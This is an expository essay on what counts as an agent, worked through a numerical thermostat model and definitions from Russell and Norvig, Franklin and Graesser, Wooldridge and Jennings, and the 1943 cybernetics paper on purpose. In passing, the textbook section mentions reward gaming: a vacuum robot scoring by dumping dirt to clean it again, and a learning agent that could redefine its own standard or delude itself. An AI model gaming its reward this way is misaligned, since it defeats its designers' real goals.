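# What counts as an agent, from thermostats to people

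## Three meanings of "agent" and a thermostat worked through

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that takes actions toward a goal. A person planning a holiday and a robot sorting parcels are both agents in this sense, and on most readings so is a living-room thermostat. An agent does not have to think, feel or be a software product to meet this definition.

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) cites a 1995 warning by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that the word might become a "noise term". Bent argues that it more or less has, and that language models made the problem worse. Part of the problem is that the word also carries several meanings older than the technical one.

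### Three uses of one word

*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) traces "agent" to the Latin *agere*, "to do or to drive". In that sense, anything that does anything is an agent, which is why chemists can speak of a chemical agent. The meanings that matter for machines are narrower and easy to confuse.

In law, an agent is someone who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the relationship. Economists use a similar idea when they study how an owner can get a hired manager to serve the owner's interests. A thermostat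 is not an agent in this sense, because it cannot consent to anything and owes nobody loyalty.

In the broad sense, an agent is anything that acts toward a goal, and it needs no principal. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed about a dozen definitions then used by builders of software agents and found that they drew on two everyday meanings, one who acts and one who acts in place of another with permission. Because anyone who acts in place of another still acts, they based their own definition on acting.

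"Agent" can also mean an AI agent product, software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. If asked to book the cheapest train on Friday, it searches, reads the results, and keeps issuing commands until it has a ticket. Suppliers and researchers define these products differently, and *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts even a component that answers a single prompt without tools. Benthall and Clark illustrate how far this commercial sense has drifted from the broad one with a robot that explores the deep sea alone, collecting unknown life forms. They write that it would not be "agentic AI" as businesses now use the term, because it is not doing multi-step work inside a company. The robot is clearly an agent in the broad sense. Using "agent" for the broad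 sense and "AI agent product" for the software, which is a special case of it, avoids confusion.

One definition of "agent" can cover both a wall thermostat and a person because it depends only on what a thing does, not on what the thing is made of or how it arrives at its actions. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* lists worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, robots, humans, companies and countries as agents, and adds, "We judge an agent by its actions." This is convenient for people who design such systems, because they can ask the same questions about every item on the list: what can it sense, what can it do, and what is it for?

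Franklin and Graesser define agents broadly and then add conditions to distinguish different kinds. They compare this to mathematics, where one defines a very general kind of space and then picks out special kinds by adding properties. A learning agent also changes with experience, and a planning agent also plans. Their basic definition requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. Humans, with their many conflicting drives, are at the high end of this class and a thermostat is at the low end. A bacterium also qualifies. Franklin and Graesser admit that this is odd ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes") and that a class this large is not much use until someone adds restrictions.

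Not everyone accepts that a thermostat is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says a thermostat has agency only in a "broad and metaphorical sense" and reserves real agency for systems that deliberate with a model of the world. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) grants that a thermostat has a minimal mandate, the temperature on its dial, but says it is not an agent because it only compares temperatures and never weighs whether a difference matters.

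### A thermostat with numbers

A room has a thermostat and an electric heater. The *environment* is everything outside the system that it can sense or affect. Here that includes the air in the room and the weather, which affects the system only by cooling the air. The *sensor* is a thermometer. The *actuator*, the part that changes the environment, is the heater. Between them is the *controller*, a device that measures a quantity and acts to keep it near a chosen value, called the *set point*. Here the set point is 20 °C.

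Engineers and AI researchers use different words for much of this. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on machines that learn from reward, uses "agent" and "environment" instead of the engineers' "controller" and "controlled system" because, according to a footnote, more readers will understand them.

The thermostat follows a three-part rule:

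- If the room is below 19 °C, turn the heater on.
- If it is above 21 °C, turn the heater off.
- Anywhere in between, leave the heater as it is.

*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses the same two thresholds in a well-known model of a thermostat. The gap between them keeps a slightly noisy thermometer from switching the heater on and off constantly, as it would with a single threshold at 20 °C. The course notes *Relay Control* call this fault chattering. Home systems usually allow half a degree to one degree Fahrenheit on either side of the set point, so one degree Celsius is a little more than usual.

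A *policy* is a rule that maps each thing a system may have sensed to an action. The current temperature alone does not determine the thermostat's action. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on whether it was on before, so the thermostat must also store that one fact.

Now the room. In every ten-minute step it loses 0.02 times the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outside, and the heater, when on, adds 0.6 °C:

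$$T_{\text{next}} = T - 0.02\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + 0.6\,h$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outside temperature, and $h$ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off.

Suppose it is 5 °C outside and the room stands at 19 °C with the heater on. The room is 14 degrees warmer than the street, so it loses 0.28 and gains 0.6, and ends the step at 19.32. The next step takes it to 19.63. After seven steps it reaches 21.11 and the heater goes off. It then loses about 0.3 degrees a step, and after seven more steps it is at 18.99, where the heater comes on again. The whole cycle takes 14 steps, or two hours and twenty minutes. (The room overshoots the limits slightly because the thermostat checks only once every ten minutes. For the same reason some starting temperatures lead to a cycle of 16 steps.)

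The cycle works by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal triggers action to shrink it. A teaching slide, *CST and the Thermostat*, lists the elements of the loop: a reference input (the dial), a sensor, a comparator that finds the difference between the dial setting and the sensor reading, an action system, and a disturbance such as an open window. The heater warms the air, which changes the reading, and the reading determines whether the heater stays on. The *goal*, in the thinnest sense of the word, is the state that this activity tends to restore, here a room within a degree or so of 20 °C.

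### The same room on a timer

Replace the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater every other hour and ignores the temperature. One line of algebra gives the result. With the heater permanently on, the room stops warming when its losses equal the heater's output, which happens at 30 degrees above the outside temperature. With the heater on for a share $s$ of the time, the average settles at

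$$T_{\text{average}} = T_{\text{out}} + 30\,s$$

For the timer $s$ is one half, so at 5 °C outside the room averages 20 °C. The timer keeps the room between about 19.1 and 20.9 °C, a slightly narrower range than the thermostat's. Someone who saw only a week of temperature readings from steady 5 °C weather would have no grounds for saying that the thermostat aims at 20 °C and the timer does not.

Then a cold front arrives and the outside temperature falls to −5 °C. With the timer, the heater keeps to the same schedule and the room cools toward 10 °C, reaching about 15 °C after six hours and about 10.5 °C after a day. With the thermostat, the heater stays on longer, roughly five-sixths of the time, and the room stays within its range apart from dips to about 18.5 °C.

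| Outside (°C) | Room on the timer, average (°C) | Room on the thermostat (°C) | Thermostat's heater is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | about 19 to 21 | half the time |
| −5 | 10 | about 18.5 to 21 | five-sixths of the time |
| −11 | 4 | 19 | always |
| −15 | 0 | 15 | always |
| 25 | 40 | 25 | never |

A window left ajar can also disturb the room. If it raises the loss per step from 0.02 to 0.03 of the temperature difference, then at 5 °C outside, the room on the timer drops to an average of 15 °C. The thermostat makes up for the extra loss by running the heater three-quarters of the time, though it has no sensor for windows. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control-engineering textbook, says one of the two main attractions of feedback is that corrections based on the gap between actual and desired values keep a system working even when the conditions governing it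 change. The thermostat and the room form a *closed loop*, in which each influences the other. The timer's loop is *open* because the timer affects the room but the room doesn't affect it. Whoever chose "every other hour" worked out in advance what would suit a 5-degree day, and the timer doesn't adjust when conditions change.

The thermostat fails too, as the lower rows of the table show. Its heater can warm the room to at most 30 degrees above the outside temperature, so when it is colder than about −11 °C outside, the room falls below 19 °C even if the heater runs constantly. The thermostat also cannot cool the room in summer. If a lamp next to the thermometer warms the sensor by three degrees, the thermostat will keep the reading near 20 °C while the room stays near 17 °C.

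Failure alone doesn't show that a thermostat lacks a goal, since people fail at things they are certainly trying to do. But when the heater can't warm the room enough, the thermostat does nothing else. A person might shut the window, put on a jumper, or decide that 17 °C is fine.

The timer could also be said to have a goal, running the heater every other hour, which it meets perfectly in any weather. It could therefore count as an agent under the definition "anything that takes actions toward a goal", unless that definition also specifies what having a goal means. Franklin and Graesser's definition excludes the timer because it doesn't sense the room, so its actions can't affect what it senses later.

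### Six systems to try a definition on

The easiest way to judge a definition of "agent" is to apply it to particular cases. Six cases are enough, ranging from something almost nobody would call an agent to something almost everybody would.

- A stone falls to the ground and stays there.
- A thermostat, the one just described, switches a heater according to a temperature reading.
- A bacterium swims up a trail of glucose toward its food.
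- A network that plays the board game Go, and whose training is over, chooses its moves by a frozen policy, that is, a learned policy that no longer changes however many games it wins or loses.
- A language model run in a loop with tools takes a task from a user, issues a command, reads what comes back, and repeats this until it stops.
- A person pursues many goals at once, can usually give reasons for them, and sometimes abandons one.

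*Agents*, a section from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, includes the wind and gravity among its examples of agents. It separates *purposive* agents, which have preferences and act on them, from the rest, which it calls "nature". On this account, treating something as purposive is a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the task. In the current edition, *Agents Situated in Environments* classes the thermostat as purposive. The thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it "arguably does not know" that they are its preferences.

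Those preferences came from a designer, and whoever lives in the house set the dial. The biologist Stuart Kauffman writes on Edge, a website of short essays by scientists, that physics has only "happenings" and no "doings". A bacterium is just a physical system, yet people readily say that it swims toward food. They say just as readily that the thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, and that its owner is trying to keep warm. Does the thermostat act toward a goal in the same sense as its owner?

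## The AI textbook definition, on which anything that senses and acts is an agent

The textbook definition of an agent that most AI students learn covers more or less anything that senses and acts, because it doesn't require a thing to have a particular kind of goal, or any goal at all.

In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its environment with sensors and acting on it with actuators. The wording has hardly changed since 1995, when the definition had "effectors" in place of "actuators". According to Franklin and Graesser, 200 colleges and universities were already using the book that year. Under this definition, a thing is an agent if somebody can view it as sensing and acting, which is a weaker condition than really sensing and acting.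 The definition also covers everything that engineers call a controller, and Russell and Norvig call the two concepts identical.

### Percepts, functions and programs

A *percept* is whatever an agent's sensors are picking up at a given moment, and the *percept sequence* is everything they have picked up so far. What the agent does can depend on the whole sequence and on built-in knowledge, but not on anything it has never perceived. The *agent function* is the complete list of what the agent would do after every possible percept sequence. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides that follow the book, writes it as

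$$f : P^{*} \to A$$

where $P^{*}$ is the set of all percept sequences and $A$ is the set of actions. The slides list thermostats among the agents, next to humans and robots.

Even a thermostat's agent function is enormous when written out as a table. Suppose the thermostat distinguishes only three readings (below 19 °C, above 21 °C, and in between) and checks once every ten minutes. It then receives 144 percepts a day, and the table for one day needs $3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{144}$ rows, or nearly $10^{69}$. The *agent program*, which runs inside the device, is three lines long. Russell and Norvig do the same calculation for a self-driving taxi with one camera. An hour of driving needs a table of more than $10^{600{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. They see the central problem of AI as getting good behaviour from a smallish program instead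 of a vast table.

The agent function describes what an agent does in response to what it senses, and the agent program describes how it produces that behavior internally. A thermostat with a bending metal strip and one with a microchip can have the same agent function, and the definition applies to both in the same way.

### Scoring an agent

The *performance measure* defines an agent's goals by scoring the sequence of states that the environment goes through. Russell and Norvig hold that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, so the measure comes from the designer or the user. A badly chosen measure can reward the wrong behavior. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for each bit of dirt it picks up can score highest by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Giving it a point for every clean square at every moment works better.

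A *rational agent* always chooses the action with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designer built in. Whether an action is rational doesn't depend on how it turns out. Someone who crosses an empty street and is hit by a door falling off an airliner did nothing irrational.

Oddly, this definition can favor the timer over the thermostat. If each earns one point for every ten-minute step that ends with the room between 19 and 21 °C, then on a steady 5 °C day the timer earns every point, while the thermostat misses a few because it slightly overshoots both limits. If the designer knew that the weather would never change, the timer would be the better choice. Russell and Norvig accept this, writing that in a completely known and predictable environment an agent "need not perceive or learn". But such agents are fragile. The timer would keep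 to its schedule through a cold front, much as a dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way home still makes the movements of plugging its nest with it.

An agent's score depends on the actual state of its environment, not on the agent's own view of it. Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents*, in the third edition of their textbook, explains that an agent that scored itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. If a lamp warms a thermostat's sensor, the thermostat's score still depends on the room's actual temperature.

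### One thermostat, upgraded four times

Russell and Norvig sort agent programs into four basic types, to any of which a designer can add learning.

A *simple reflex agent* responds to the current percept and nothing else. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, describes a thermostat of this type with two rules: if it is too cold, heating on; if the temperature is fine, heating off. The thermostat with a gap between 19 and 21 °C is already slightly more than this, since inside the gap it has to store whether the heater was on. (A second sensor on the heater would make the stored fact unnecessary.)

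A *model-based reflex agent* keeps track of things it cannot currently sense. It needs a model of how the world changes and of how the world affects its sensors. A thermostat given the room equation from the previous section can work out the outside temperature without an outdoor thermometer. If the heater is off and the room drops from 20 to 19.7 °C in one step, dividing the 0.3-degree loss by 0.02 gives a 15-degree difference between inside and outside, so it is 5 °C outside. A new rule can use that estimate to turn the heater on at 19.5 °C instead of 19 when it is below freezing outside. At −5 °C outside, that rule keeps the room from dropping to 18.5. The estimate can be wrong if, for example, the window is ajar. The room then loses 0.45 degrees, and the thermostat estimates that it is −2.5 °C outside when it is really 5.

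A *goal-based agent* also has a description of the state it should bring about, and uses its model to find actions that lead there. Suppose a room is at 15 °C overnight and the goal is to reach 20 °C by seven in the morning. If it is 5 °C outside, the equation gives fifteen steps of heating, so the heater must come on at 4:30. At −5 °C, it gives thirty-five steps, so the heater must come on at 1:10. If the owner decides to get up at six, only the goal changes, whereas a reflex thermostat would need a different rule for every combination of outdoor temperature and wake-up time.

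A goal only divides outcomes into successes and failures. A *utility-based agent* has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent is said to prefer, so it can weigh one thing against another. Suppose a warm room is worth 10 points if the owner comes home tonight and nothing if not, and heating it uses fuel worth 3 points. If the owner comes home with probability $p$, heating has an expected utility of $10p - 3$. A utility-based thermostat should therefore heat the room only if $p$ is above 0.3, while a goal-based one would heat it even if the house were empty.

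A *learning agent* changes its own program. The thermostat described so far becomes one component, the performance element, alongside three others. A critic measures results against a fixed standard, a learning element adjusts the rules or the model, and a problem generator suggests experiments. After the owner insulates the loft, 0.02 is the wrong number, and a learning thermostat can correct it by tracking how the room cools. It might switch the heater off for an hour on a mild night to take the measurement. The thermostat must not be able to change the standard, or it could score perfectly by redefining 15 °C as comfortable.

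All five thermostats are agents to the same degree. The types describe how an agent chooses its actions, and being an agent doesn't require any particular way of choosing.

### Lamps, corporations and dogs

Poole and Mackworth don't require an agent to sense. The second edition of their textbook, *Agents*, defines an agent as "something that acts in an environment" and gives a lamp and a corporation as examples. A lamp qualifies because it lights a room. The second edition dropped two of the first edition's examples, the wind and gravity.

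Poole and Mackworth treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption, so the same thing can count as purposive in one model and not in another. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, they say that someone modelling a search for drugs should treat the sniffer dog as purposive, but that for another application the dog may be just part of the environment.

Russell and Norvig face the same choice when they ask whether their taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent or as an object obeying physics. They count the vehicle as an agent if its behaviour is best described as maximizing a performance measure that depends on what the taxi does. A car competing for the same parking space meets this test, but an empty car rolling downhill does not, even if it is just as dangerous.

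### Keeping ordinary programs out

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary computer programs. They objected that Russell and Norvig's could not, because every program senses and acts if its environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. Franklin and Graesser's own definition has five clauses, most of which rule something out.

- The system is *situated in an environment and part of it*. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark, because a thing is an agent only relative to some environment.
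- It *senses and acts*, without anyone having to feed it input or interpret its output. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, adds that a hammer changes the position of a nail but is only an instrument. The carpenter acts.
- It does so *over time*. A payroll program runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.
- It *pursues its own agenda*.
- Its actions *affect what it senses later*. The payroll program's output does not normally change its next input. A spell checker that runs on request is typically not an agent either, though one that watches a person type and corrects the text on the fly might be.

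These clauses don't reliably exclude payroll programs. One could start itself on the last day of each month and first read the bank balance, which its own payments lowered the month before. Its payments would then affect what it senses later, and it would keep running in about the sense that a thermostat checking every ten minutes does. Franklin and Graesser expected such cases and wrote that their definition "must fail around the edges".

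A system's "own agenda" can consist of goals that a designer built in, so the condition doesn't require the system to choose its aims. Franklin traces every agenda to *drives*, basic sources of motivation that evolution or a designer supplies and from which more specific goals branch off. A thermostat has one hardwired drive, to keep the temperature within a range. When Franklin describes a hardwired drive, he is describing a causal mechanism.

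So "own" mostly means that the goal has to be in the workings of the thing rather than in the head of its user. This excludes the hammer but not the timer, whose mechanism pushes toward running the heater every other hour as reliably as the thermostat's pushes toward 20 °C. Only the clauses about sensing exclude the timer.

But where we locate the goal matters when the mechanism does something other than what the user wants. With the lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat holds the reading at 20 °C as usual. By Russell and Norvig's performance measure, which belongs to the owner, it is failing by three degrees. We can predict the heater from the mechanism, but we need the owner's measure to decide whether to move the lamp. Looking for an agenda in a mechanism also requires a way to tell a goal from any other regular effect. Control theorists answer that a goal is what a system corrects its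 errors toward.

### Four properties for software

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, described a "weak notion" of agency that they thought most researchers could accept. An agent in this sense is a computer system with four properties:

- *autonomy*: it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- *social ability*: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people;
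- *reactivity*: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- *pro-activeness*: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals instead of only responding.

They called it weak because many AI researchers also wanted to describe agents in terms of knowledge, belief and intention. A thermostat still doesn't meet it, because a thermostat doesn't communicate with others or take the initiative. Wooldridge's later textbook chapter lists reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability as the marks of an *intelligent* agent, and defines a plain agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. Any control system can count as an agent under that definition, and the chapter gives the thermostat as a "simple (and overused)" example.

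Pro-activeness is also easy to achieve on its own. Wooldridge points out that every procedure a programmer writes has a goal, which is the result it should produce. It is hard to keep working toward a goal and still drop it when circumstances change. Wooldridge thinks few people do this well, as some managers cling to a doomed project and others never stick with one.

"Autonomy" causes confusion because these definitions use it in different senses. Wooldridge and Jennings use it to mean working without supervision, which a thermostat does. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that standard, an ordinary thermostat has practically none.

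### Is a calculator an agent?

The argument for such a wide definition is practical. In Russell and Norvig's approach, a designer starts by specifying the performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. For an automated taxi, the performance measure includes safe and legal trips, the environment includes roads and other traffic, the actuators include the steering and brakes, and the sensors include cameras. One could write the same kind of list for a human taxi driver. Designers can therefore compare systems without first deciding whether they have beliefs or minds.

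A solution for one system can also work for another. A self-driving taxi that uses only the current video frame cannot always distinguish a car that is braking from one that just has its tail lights on. Storing the previous frame solves the problem, as storing whether the heater was on does for the thermostat.

The definition covers nearly everything, an obvious objection that Russell and Norvig concede. Their example is a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that perceives the keys for "2 + 2 =" and chooses to display "4". They say this analysis "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". They describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else.

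Clocks are harder to classify. A plain wall clock has no sensors, so it should fall outside the definition. But Russell and Norvig also discuss agents with no sensors, and note that such an agent may still achieve its goals. If those are agents, a clock and the heater's timer seem to be agents too. A clock that sets itself by a radio signal does have a sensor. Franklin and Graesser's last clause excludes both the radio clock and the calculator, because moving the hands does not change the signal and displaying "4" does not press any keys.

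The reply about tools is good enough for an engineer, because a tool can be useful even if it can also be applied where it doesn't help. But if the definition excludes nothing, we learn almost nothing about a thing from being told that it is an agent. We learn more only from the separate judgement that describing it this way is helpful, and the definition gives no rule for making that judgement. Two people with different purposes could disagree about the same device and both be right, which raises the question of whether agency is in the device at all or only in the description.

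### The six systems

Franklin and Graesser placed the thermostat, the bacterium and the human themselves. Most of the other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Russell and Norvig | Poole and Mackworth | Franklin and Graesser | Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Not usefully | Not purposive; part of nature | No, it senses nothing | No |
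| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, purposive | Yes, at the low end | No, neither social nor pro-active |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes, purposive if that suits the model | Yes | No, not a computer system |
| Go network, training over | Yes | Yes, purposive | Yes, while it is playing | Doubtful, it communicates only by moves |
| Language model in a loop with tools | Yes | Yes, purposive | Yes, while the task lasts | Yes |
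| Person | Yes | Yes, purposive | Yes, at the high end | No, though a person has all four properties |

Whether the Go network is an agent depends on where one draws its boundary. Taken alone, it turns a board position into a move, much as a calculator turns keystrokes into digits. In a match, each move changes the board, the opponent replies, and the network receives the new position as input. Together, the network and the program that runs the match therefore meet Franklin and Graesser's clauses. The network's frozen policy doesn't matter, because all four definitions treat learning as optional.

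The language model in a loop is the only one of the six that meets all four definitions, including one that is three decades old. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a 1994 description of a "softbot", a software robot that acts through commands that move or compress files and senses through commands that report where it is and what is there. Their survey opens with an imagined digital assistant that looks into travel arrangements without being asked. Both descriptions would fit an AI agent product today.

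The words "can be viewed as" allow us to treat the pull of gravity as the stone's percept and the fall as its action. The only reason not to is the one Russell and Norvig gave for the calculator. Calling the stone an agent adds nothing, because the law of falling bodies already predicts everything it will do.

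## The control-theory definition, on which purpose is error correction

In control theory, a system has a purpose if it acts to shrink the gap between its present state and a goal. This is narrower than the textbook definition of an agent, because the system must use what it senses to correct what it does, not just sense and act.

Engineers built such systems long before anyone connected them with purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes a water clock that Ktesibios invented in the third century BC, which kept its water at a constant level much as the float in a modern toilet tank does. The classic statement of the theory is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.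 The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells.

### Sorting behavior from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object's inputs, its outputs and how the two are related, and ignore its internal structure. They define *behavior* as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. This covers nearly everything, so they divide it into classes.

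"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behavior *active* if the object supplies the energy for it and *passive* if the energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown ball. It also classes a bird's soaring as passive, because the energy the bird uses stays outside it. A thermostat with its heater is active, since the cold air triggers the heater but doesn't power it.

Active behavior is *purposeful* if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but defends the idea by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, and the muscle movements follow automatically.

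"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to favor no result. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it doesn't move toward a final condition. The same is true of the heater's timer. A target-seeking torpedo, however, is purposeful in itself.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behavior *teleological* if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal keep correcting it. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it ends before anything the snake sees during the strike could change its movement. This is inconsistent with the paper's suggestion that all purposeful behavior requires negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by distinguishing a signal that only starts the behavior from signals that continuously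 adjust it.

Finally, feedback behavior may be *predictive*. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse will be. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, but there is no evidence that it predicts where a moving source is heading. The cat's prediction is first-order, because the cat has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and using a sling or a bow is of a higher order still. A bloodhound doesn't predict while trailing, because it can smell where the trail is but not where the quarry is going. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that humans may differ from other mammals partly in the orders of prediction they can reach.

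### Corrections that overshoot

Feedback can also make an error worse. Suppose that a light-seeking machine is pointing 10 degrees away from its target, and that each correction turns it by $k$ times the current error $e$:

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - k)\,e$$

With $k = 0.5$ the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. With $k = 1.5$ the errors are 10, −5 and 2.5, so the machine overshoots each time but still settles. With $k = 2.5$ the errors are 10, −15, 22.5 and −33.75, so the machine swings more widely each time and misses.

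Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. These patients show no obvious problem at rest, but when they carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more as it gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison helped their case because it led to a claim about the brain that physiologists could test.

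The patient is also an awkward case for the definition. By the paper's own account, feedback that swings out of control like this has become positive at some frequencies. It therefore no longer corrects the error, yet the patient is plainly still trying to drink.

### Purpose without a cause in the future

Scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. If a torpedo turns left in order to hit a ship, a hit that hasn't happened yet appears to explain the turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had been right to reject such causes but wrong to reject purpose along with them.

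On their account, the torpedo's present error controls its movement. It turns left because a sound or other signal is reaching it from the left. The same explanation holds even if the ship escapes. Similarly, the 20 on a thermostat's dial refers to a temperature the room may reach later, but the dial's position is a fact about the present. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes having present effects, with the causation running in a circle. A system can therefore be both fully deterministic and teleological.

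The paper also makes the stranger claim that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this needlessly radical, and thinks it most likely meant that causes belong to the study of an object's insides and purposes to the study of its behavior. The stronger claim is unnecessary because every cause in the loop comes before its effect.

### Richard Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor disagreed with almost every step. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behavior is any change relative to the surroundings, then a still object with things moving around it, such as a lamppost in a busy street, is behaving. This objection matters little, because the later divisions exclude the lamppost.

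Goals that don't exist are a more serious problem. Nahas recounts Taylor's example of the Holy Grail, which King Arthur's knights search for with an obvious purpose. If there is no Grail, they can't reach any correlation with it in time or space, and it can't send them signals. Similarly, the adult form that an organism grows toward doesn't exist yet. And a torpedo's purpose is surely to destroy the ship, not just to touch it.

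Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also destroys itself. We call only the hit its goal, perhaps because we know that navies use torpedoes to hit ships.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to their critic in the same issue of the journal, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They said there was little in their earlier paper "to which he does not emphatically object". They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is controlled by a human driver or by mechanical sense organs and controls. Either way, the man would see the same swerves and have the same reason to jump out of the way. They also widened their classification and, according to Nahas, now allowed that passive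 things such as a compass needle can behave purposefully.

The car is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no machine could have a purpose, but it doesn't explain how knights can seek a Grail that may not exist. A better answer would have been that the goal is inside the object pursuing it. A thermostat can heat a room toward 20 °C even if the room has never been that warm, because it compares its reading with a stored set point. Likewise, the knights have an idea of the Grail, whether or not it exists. But the 1943 method deliberately excludes what is inside the object.

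Taylor also worried that we supply the torpedo's goal ourselves, and experiments can answer part of this worry. If the torpedo's goal were simply to blow up, it should turn toward a rock placed off to one side, closer than the ship, but it will not. Still, no experiment on its steering can distinguish the goal of hitting the ship from the goal of sinking it, so Taylor was right that we supply some of the goal. Taylor's own account of purpose excludes the torpedo because it requires a desire and a belief that the behavior will help satisfy that desire.

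Including the compass needle in the definition was a mistake. The needle swings back to north after a push, but so many ordinary physical things return to one state when pushed that the definition would now include far too much.

### The ball in the bowl

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed behavior has two marks. It is *plastic*, meaning it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent*, meaning it adjusts when something threatens to prevent the goal. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push from any side, unless the push sends it over the rim. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the ball's behavior has both marks, though nobody thinks the ball is really directed to a goal.

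A return after a push doesn't prove that anything is sensing the temperature, because a room with its heater on a timer also returns, like the ball. Suppose it is a steady 5 °C outside and someone leaves the door open until the room falls to five degrees below its usual cycle. A cooler room loses less heat, so the room warms up again, and a day later it is within about 0.3 degrees of where it would have been. A thermostat would get the room back into its range in about two hours.

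The original 1943 scheme excluded the ball as passive, because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. But the source of energy is a poor criterion. The float in a toilet tank is a standard example of negative feedback, yet the incoming water supplies all the energy, so by this criterion the float is about as passive as a soaring bird.

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that the laws of nature allow any value of one to occur with any value of another. The ball in its bowl fails this requirement, because the laws of mechanics determine the force that pulls it back from its position. Nagel contrasts the ball with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that spread apart as a steam engine speeds up and thereby reduce its steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, its arms can have any spread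 at any engine speed. Likewise, if we cut a thermostat's sensor wire, the heater can be on or off at any room temperature.

Bedau argues that six ways of making this condition precise all fail. Requiring two independent variables excludes a simple pendulum but admits one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber pendulum but admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet. Requiring those forces to be coordinated as well excludes a genuinely goal-directed system. A mammal's kidneys and muscles keep its blood at about 90 percent water, but each responds only to the blood. Requiring the disturbing force to be independent of the restoring force also fails, because a working goal-directed system adjusts the restoring force to match the disturbing one.

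Nagel's revised condition therefore does not count any match that the system itself produces. Bedau replies that the bowl produces one too, since nothing brings the ball back if the bowl is shattered. Requiring an indirect causal connection does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than any other pendulum.

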